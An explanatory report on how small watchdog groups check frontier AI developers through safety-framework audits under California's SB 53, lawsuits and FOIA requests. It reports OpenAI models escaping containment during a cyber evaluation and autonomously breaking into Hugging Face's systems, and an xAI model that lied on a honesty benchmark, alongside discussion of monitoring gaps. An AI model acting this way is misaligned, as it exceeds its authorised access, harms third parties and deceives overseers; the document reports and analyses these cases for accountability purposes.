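# How small advocacy organisations use lawsuits and disclosure to check AI developers

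## Who the outside monitors are and what limits them

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The United States has only a few, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, judge the results themselves and decide much of what the public learns about them. Governments check some of this, and so does a loose collection of outside monitors, which are organisations that don't belong to the developer, take its money or hold state power over it.

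Many of these organisations have fewer than ten staff and depend on grants and donations. They read what companies publish, request government records, urge officials to act, sue, and file briefs in other people's lawsuits. None of them can order a company to do anything, so they can only bring a fact or a legal claim to someone with more power, usually a judge or a state official and sometimes a journalist.

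### The organisations

The Midas Project is a watchdog that works mostly by reading safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The group's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to these policies and breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group complains that the companies write the standards they are graded against. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

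The Midas Project began with little money. In a late-2024 funding appeal, its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote that he was its only full-time employee, that volunteers helped, and that it had spent under $25,000 since the summer. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000. He also admitted that the group did not yet have a strong record of changing what AI companies do. The Midas Project refuses contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders.

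Encode is a policy group that works mainly on legislation, including SB 53. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, and it had three full-time employees in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). OpenAI's strategy chief has complained that Encode does not fully disclose its funding. Encode says Elon Musk, whose lawsuit against OpenAI it partly supported, does not fund it.

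Public-interest law firms differ from the other monitors because they can act for clients. Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team* lists seven people, including a fellow and a consultant, and a board of three. An earlier donation page, Tech Justice Law Project's *Donate Now*, describes the organisation as an initiative of an existing charity, Campaign for Accountability, so it did not have to set up everything itself. It applies old legal doctrines, such as product liability and wrongful death, to new software, as Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* explains. In 2024 it sued the chatbot company Character.AI, the company's founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, over the death of her teenage son.

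Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which started in 2024, also employs lawyers but mostly works without an injured client. The work it lists includes briefs in other parties' cases, requests for government records and petitions to state attorneys general, who are the chief law officers of US states and can enforce consumer, charity and AI safety law for the public.

Public Citizen is much older, founded by Ralph Nader in 1971 as a consumer organisation. Unlike most of the others, it has members across the country. In November 2026 it joined three younger groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund, in a suit to stop five developers from building new frontier models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the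 complaint for them, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Small groups often rely on outside lawyers in this way.

Published income figures are patchy. Grantable's *The Tech Oversight Project* puts the 2024 revenue of that organisation, a Washington group that campaigns for antitrust law against large technology companies, at about $910,000. The group says that all its money comes from philanthropic organisations, such as Omidyar Network. A job advert, LASST's *Lawyer* (2026), offered $150,000 to $180,000 a year for one mid-level lawyer. At that salary, Tech Oversight's entire revenue would pay for five or six lawyers and leave almost nothing for rent, experts or other staff. By contrast, Anthropic's planned share sale could value that company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force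 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new*.

Most of these groups have no mass membership. A trade union or a large environmental club collects dues from many thousands of people, who can often vote on its leaders. A typical AI watchdog has donors, a small board and a mailing list, so it can lose its income when a few funders change their minds. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety law, once told readers that it would close within 30 days unless it received new money. Nobody outside the board can vote out the leadership, so it is fair to ask whom such a group represents. And when a lawsuit requires a person whom the defendant has harmed, a group of three employees has no membership to search for one, as a large club does.

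### Why anyone relies on them

Ordinary users and the wider public have the most to gain from a check on AI developers, but they are badly placed to organise one. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a shared benefit, such as a court order that makes a developer test its models properly, is worth V to a group as a whole and costs C to obtain. A member who receives a fraction F of the benefit gains F × V, and will pay the full cost alone only if F × V is greater than C.

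In a hypothetical case where 50 million users each value a court order protecting them at $2, the order is worth $100 million to them together, far more than the $1 million cost of a lawsuit. But nobody would fund that lawsuit to gain $2. Each user also has little reason to contribute even $1, because one dollar will not decide whether the suit goes ahead, and users who pay nothing get the same protection if it succeeds. A handful of companies, each with billions of dollars at stake, do not face this problem.

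Olson argued that large groups organise when they can offer something that only contributors get. Unions and professional associations sell insurance, journals or access to jobs alongside their lobbying. AI watchdogs have almost nothing similar to offer. Instead, they find a donor who cares enough about the whole outcome to pay a large share of C alone, often for moral reasons. Olson built his theory for economic interests, and it explains moral motives less well. The drawback of relying on donors is that they have a large say in which problems get a watchdog.

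*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. When a system did tangible harm to an identifiable person, that person usually started the dispute. Public-interest groups also acted on behalf of whole populations when the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute to anyone. The researchers chose their cases for variety, so the study can describe who does what but not how likely it is that someone will contest a diffuse harm.

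Governments have their own reasons for wanting outside monitors. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies, and the distinction also applies to regulators overseeing companies. Under "police patrol" oversight, the overseer looks for violations by inspecting a sample of what the agency does. Under "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups spot violations, complain and seek a remedy, and it acts mainly when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. With patrols, legislators spend time on conduct that troubles nobody and still miss violations outside the sample. Fire alarms direct their attention to what voters mind and leave much of the cost with the people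 who complain.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also requires them to publish documents that anyone can compare with their conduct, but the publishing requirement only works if someone makes that comparison.

Routine government oversight of AI is scarce. The foreword to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 28 of 135 governments had set up independent oversight bodies for AI. The index covers AI policy in general, with data up to September 2025, so it is only a rough guide to who watches the frontier developers. The more serious problem is that outside monitoring depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. Rejected applicants may
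notice a biased hiring tool, but a developer that skips a test for dangerous abilities may harm no one until something goes badly wrong.

### What stands in their way

Even if its complaint is correct, an organisation that sues needs standing, which is the right to bring that particular case and depends on what the organisation has suffered. In a US federal court, it must show an injury in fact, a harm that is real, personal and either present or imminent. A watchdog that catches a developer ignoring its own safety framework usually hasn't been harmed by the breach.

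Lawyers have several ways around this. A group can rely on harm to its members (associational standing), though this is the hardest route for a group without members. It can claim harm to itself (organisational standing), for instance because it had to move staff or money from other work to respond to what the defendant did (diversion of resources). Or a law firm can represent someone with an injury of their own, as Tech Justice Law did for Garcia.

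Besides standing, plaintiffs also need a law that lets private parties sue, known as a private right of action. SB 53 gives outsiders no such right when a developer violates its safety framework, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is broader and lets some private plaintiffs seek court orders against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the four groups that sued in November 2026 built their case on it, as described in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

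Outside monitors also have trouble getting evidence. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argued that firms' property rights in their algorithms shield them from scrutiny, and that the companies designing AI know far more about it than the public does. She was writing about discrimination, but the gap in knowledge is at least as wide for safety tests on unreleased models. Pi and colleagues list avoiding scrutiny as one of six common ways institutions respond to a challenge.

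Outsiders may have to rely on a company's own account of an incident, as happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, reported a break-in involving more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later, KQED reported, OpenAI announced that its own models, including one it had not yet released, had carried out the attack. Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its servers, but the explanation of which models had done it, and how, came from OpenAI's investigation.

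US lawsuits can overcome secrecy through discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. But a plaintiff normally reaches discovery only after a judge has found the complaint plausible enough to proceed, and a plausible complaint needs facts. Outsiders therefore get their initial facts from published documents, government files and insiders. LASST can pay legal costs for whistleblowers, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies.

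The last limit is the market. Customers can discipline a careless company by leaving when they can tell which rival is better and enough of them go. The AI Now Institute, a research group that takes no corporate money, criticises the "consolidation of power in very few companies". With so few developers at the frontier, a customer who leaves one over a safety failure will probably end up with another that is rushing to the same schedule and also evaluates its own safety. Losing one subscriber's fee makes no noticeable difference to a company of this size. Large business customers have more influence, though they may care more about price and reliability than about catastrophic risk. Many of those at risk are not customers, and cancelling a ChatGPT subscription would not have protected Hugging Face.

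Market concentration also limits the monitors' own work. Anyone who wants to test a leading closed model has to use the developer's service and accept its terms. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that those terms discourage honest safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. With so few developers, a tester banned by one loses access to a large share of the leading models. Open-weight models are an exception, since their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run them without permission. But testing an open model reveals little about the safeguards on another developer's closed one.

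### The tools compared

Outside monitors have five main tools. A lawsuit is the only one that requires standing from the start, and the one that can end in an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) or a consent decree (a settlement that the court adopts as its own order and can enforce). An amicus brief, a written argument that a non-party files in a case, costs far less. LASST filed one in 2026, joined by 28 scholars and groups, to defend a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. xAI, Musk's AI company, had challenged the law. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief.

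| Tool | Is standing needed? | What it costs | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what developers publish | No | Staff time; the Midas Project started on under $25,000 | A public allegation that a company broke its commitments or the law |
| Requesting government records | No; a requester whom an agency refuses can usually sue over the refusal | Staff time and modest fees, more if the request ends in court | Documents in government hands, but not a company's private files |
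| Petitioning attorneys general and regulators | No | Staff and lawyers' time | An investigation or enforcement case, if the official chooses to act |
| Suing | Yes | Often years of lawyers' time, at $150,000 or more a year for each lawyer on staff | Discovery, an injunction, a settlement or a consent decree |
| Acting in other people's cases | No, for an amicus brief; the court's or the parties' consent is often necessary | Typically weeks of a lawyer's time | An argument in front of the judge, with no discovery and no control over the case |

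## Checking what developers publish against what the law requires

AI developers' safety frameworks promise particular responses if a model becomes dangerous in specified ways. With each new model, the developer also publishes a report, often called a system card, on how dangerous it found the model to be. If the report describes such a danger but not the promised response, a reader with no inside access can identify a possible breach of the framework. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, such a breach may also violate California law.

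### From a published promise to a possible breach

The work starts with keeping copies, because developers revise their frameworks, often at the same web address, and a group alleging a breach has to show which version applied on the day of the release. Trackers therefore save each version with the time of capture and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Someone still has to read each alert about a new version, since many of the changes are trivial. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracking service, flagged a change to an OpenAI governance document between 18 and 21 July 2026 that only replaced one link with a link to a newer article.

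The monitor then rewrites the framework as a list of if-then commitments, noting each one's trigger, promised response, deadline and any exceptions. The exact wording matters because a company that promises a safeguard "before external deployment" can let its own staff use the model without it, and a company that promises only to "consider" a measure can decline to take it without breaking the promise.

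The next step is the comparison with the report on each new model, and sometimes the clue is a missing report. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project reasonably inferred that users had spent those seven days with an unannounced model, but only Google knows which model was running.

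Finally, the monitor asks whether any law makes the promise binding. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it misled consumers. If a statute requires the company to follow the document, breaking the promise can also lead to a penalty. Some developers now have two documents, so it matters which one they have designated as their legal framework.

### What SB 53 requires

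SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The law therefore doesn't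 cover a chatbot's part in one teenager's death, the subject of the Garcia lawsuit.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The requirement to comply makes the company's own promises legally binding. The statute lists ten topics the framework must address, such as danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models internally, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them.

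| Duty | Who has it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Large developers | The text, but only part of the conduct |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | The report, minus redactions |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | Nothing; the summaries are exempt from public records requests |
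| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban also covers statements about following their framework | The statement, but often not the facts behind it |

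The ban on false statements doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

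Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, which apply only to large developers and reach at most $1 million per violation. The California courts would have to decide whether private plaintiffs can rely on SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law. A California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 describes a draft that would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a later California Legislature analysis. Outside monitors now do some of the checking that auditors would have done, but without the access auditors would have had.

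SB 53's incident rules are narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. So does a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Callahan, in *OpenAI's Rogue Agent Breach Exposes a Regulatory Vacuum California Can't Close*, argued that the reporting duty does not cover containment failures during evaluations, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the law's text is less clear. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, which is not obviously a test designed to elicit deception of OpenAI itself, so that exception may not apply. But nobody was hurt, and exploiting a software flaw to escape may not count as "deceptive". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own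 cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California that August to extend the law to the monitoring of models during development. The chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could also shield OpenAI from smaller rivals.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The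 act is stricter than SB 53 about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The attorney general again enforces the law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project made its allegation against OpenAI within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release on 5 February 2026, using only two public documents.

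One was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A table lists the ability that triggers each level, the harm OpenAI fears from it and the safeguards OpenAI will require. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The safeguards column for that level has separate entries for misuse (people using the model to do harm) and misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving it). OpenAI promised misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", and that entry sets no further condition.

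The other was OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations. The card describes the misuse safeguards at length, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users. For internal use, OpenAI described a monitoring system that reviewed the model's activity after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

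OpenAI had thus come close to admitting that the safeguards were missing, but it disputed that it had promised them. In a note in the same card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework, but in the column on harms. OpenAI wrote there that a model with long-range autonomy that could bypass its technical safeguards might undermine its ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a safeguard seems pointless when the danger it guards against is absent. But the text favours the Midas Project. OpenAI attached conditions to other duties in the same cell, such as "for external deployment", and could have added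 one about autonomy. A second table has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If that entry covers models that are both autonomous and highly capable, the cybersecurity entry adds little under OpenAI's reading. When the framework came out in April 2025, the AI policy commentator Zach Stein-Perlman observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered these safeguards.

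The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not establish that the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the rule's wording did not look ambiguous to him.

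The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in how it completed them. US government testers saw it keep finding new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security firm. This evidence doesn't establish whether the model met OpenAI's definition, which requires it to complete something like an entire cyberattack without human direction.

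California's attorney general took no visible action at the time. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The public often can't see what happens to a complaint after someone files it.

OpenAI had said that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May it instead published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework for SB 53. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new document's middle cybersecurity tier repeats much of the old definition of High, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" for that tier, without specifying any particular safeguard. The new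 document also omits the disputed rule.

If OpenAI released the same model today, the Midas Project would have a much weaker claim that OpenAI had broken the framework SB 53 requires it to follow. The group could still argue that OpenAI had made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The old framework's legal status got little attention in February, when OpenAI's reported defence was about what the document meant. By July, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

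That month's attack on Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's February defence as applied to its newer models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the models had worked on their own over a weekend and asked where the safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it proves nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does suggest that the missing safeguards were worth arguing about. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools.

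OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI changed its practice faster than the framework's text, and by 18 November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company presented this monitoring as a response to the Hugging Face incident and did not credit the February complaint.

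### Vague promises and loosened ones

Vague wording can protect a company even after a serious incident. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and Johnston both thought the models responsible appeared to qualify. But Johnston admitted to Nolan that the threshold might require more severe flaws than those the models had used. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about it. In September, OpenAI rated a different model, Astra, as Critical and said it was the first to receive that rating.

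Precise promises are easier to check. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The Midas Project could identify the problem by comparing the two numbers. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project rejected that exception, arguing that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit. Because outsiders can check numbers so easily, companies have a reason to leave them out of future frameworks.

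SB 53 does little to stop a company loosening its promises. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the justification doesn't have to be convincing. The 30-day period also makes compliance harder to track. A company could change a rule, release a model under it and publish the change weeks later, so a monitor who checked the website on release day would compare the model with the old framework.

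Anthropic separated its promises from its legal duties before OpenAI did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments, including one to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework for that law, which set risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

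The Midas Project concludes from these cases that the law needs minimum standards and independent verification. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed rules, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good ones. Ball is probably right about technical thresholds. His argument is less persuasive against narrower rules that require no technical judgement from legislators, such as one requiring a company to publish a weakened promise before it releases a model that would have broken the old one.

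### What a careful reader cannot see

A company can also formally follow its framework and still give a misleading picture of its models. Its estimates of its own research speed are especially hard to check. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). AI that speeds up AI research can leave less time to notice and fix dangerous abilities. Outsiders had little evidence for testing Anthropic's claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the 186 pages, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was moderately reassured, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

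METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. Any expert reader can see that kind of flaw, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that its updated review had anticipated.

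Outside groups would find it harder to catch a wrong number than a gap in an argument. To check how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, they would need the company's internal records, which SB 53 gives them no right to see.

A watchdog would struggle to build a complaint under SB 53 even if it could prove that a developer had understated the speed-up. Faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the statute, so a lawyer would first have to connect it to one, such as a model evading control. The developer could then argue that its estimate was reasonable and made in good faith. Employees are better placed to know whether it was. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so an outside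 group may never learn of them.

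## Obtaining records that developers and governments do not publish

Some of what a developer leaves out of its published reports is available in government files, in the documents it must file before selling shares to the public, or from its staff. Trials also make internal documents public, but few small groups can wait for one. Government files are the easiest place to start because requesting them takes little more than a well-written letter.

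### Asking the government

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. It doesn't cover a company's own files, or those of Congress, the courts and the president's closest advisers. A request about a developer can therefore produce only what the company sent to an agency or what officials wrote about it, such as contracts, test results and emails. States have similar laws for their own agencies, and the European Union and Britain have separate access rules.

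Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used FOIA in 2026 to try to obtain the federal rules on releasing AI models. In June, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most capable models before release. Selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. Officials finished the framework by 1 August but would not publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies had agreed to it at a White House meeting.

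A good request names specific documents, because a request for everything about a subject can match so many emails that the agency has a reason to delay. Protect Democracy's letters of 7 August, published as *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), requested the framework's full text and records identifying the participating companies and the government's legal authority. They also requested the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy sent the same six requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, because each agency searches only its own files.

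The letters contain several requests that any small group could copy. Protect Democracy asked each agency to release any parts of a document it could lawfully disclose, list everything it withheld and why, and provide records of how it had searched. It also asked the agencies to waive their fees, as the law allows for disclosures in the public interest, and capped what it would pay at $100 if they refused.

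An agency has 20 working days to respond to a request, and can generally take ten more in unusual circumstances. Requesters can ask for faster processing if they mainly spread information to the public and the public urgently needs to know about some government activity. The agency must decide whether to grant faster processing within ten calendar days. To show that it qualified, Protect Democracy cited court rulings in its favour and a newsletter list of about 47,000 people, which a new watchdog would struggle to match.

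Agencies often miss the deadlines for answering Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates requests for journalists, reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. A developer may have released several new models by the time the records arrive.

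### Suing over a refusal

A requester can sue as soon as an agency misses its deadline. If the agency refuses on time, the requester normally has to appeal within the agency first. ONCD told Protect Democracy on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days, and the group appealed the next day. Commerce and the Treasury did not answer the request for faster treatment, and the science office asked the group to resend its request by another route. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September (*Complaint*, 2026). The ordinary 20 days had not yet run out, so its best claim at that point was for faster treatment.

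Standing stops many watchdogs from suing developers, but it is rarely a problem in suits for government records. Congress gave everyone a right to these records, so an agency that wrongly refuses a request denies the requester something they are personally entitled to. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court said that FOIA requesters need only show that they asked for specific records and did not get them. A small group with no members can meet that test as easily as a large membership organisation can.

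Courts have applied the same idea beyond single requests. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a government watchdog, sued after the Centers for Disease Control closed its FOIA office. A judge held that the closure had caused the group an "informational injury", according to Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward*. But a requester with standing can still lose if one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies.

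### What agencies can withhold

Exemption 4 matters most for records about AI companies. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court widened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop had taken in food stamps. Since 1974, courts had generally asked whether releasing information that companies had to submit would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The justices left open whether the assurance is essential.

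A developer that gives an agency a safety test result therefore no longer has to show that a rival could profit from seeing it. It mainly has to show that it keeps such results private, which gives more protection to more secretive companies. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, would have required that release cause genuine harm to the owner's business. Requesters can still point to a 2016 amendment that lets agencies withhold a record only if they foresee harm from releasing it, though courts have disagreed about what that adds to Exemption 4.

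Exemption 5 protects internal government documents, including legal advice and officials' discussions before a decision. It is meant to let officials argue frankly without worrying that their drafts will become public. Agencies normally can't use it to withhold rules they have adopted, which the Supreme Court called "working law" in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975). The exemption also covers confidential advice to the president, and courts have treated that claim as harder to overcome, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

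### What Protect Democracy got back

In September the group narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

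The government did have to supply a list of the withheld records, known as a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes its contents:

| Withheld records | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberation |
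| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners had clearance, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The refusal was still informative. The rules for reviewing the most powerful AI models apparently run to seven pages. Officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework. When asked for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed to a draft of the president's order, which suggests its search found no separate legal opinion. The index listed no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

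Some of the grounds look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only properly classified records, yet in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Agencies can sometimes classify a record after a request, but only by following special procedures. The claim of internal deliberation is also weak for a finished framework that officials have shown to the companies it covers, though it is much stronger for the draft order.

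It is harder to predict whether a court would order the release of the trusted partners' names. The government argued that it had drawn them from confidential customer lists, which fits *Argus Leader* well. Protect Democracy could answer that whom to clear is the government's own decision and not a company's secret. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of 6 November.

Requests for records about the government's own use of AI have had mixed results. Democracy Forward, a legal group, obtained records about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but sued the housing and state departments after they produced nothing. Student Defense (2026) sued the Education Department over five unanswered requests. These requests don't depend on what a developer chose to share, but they reveal little about how developers test their models.

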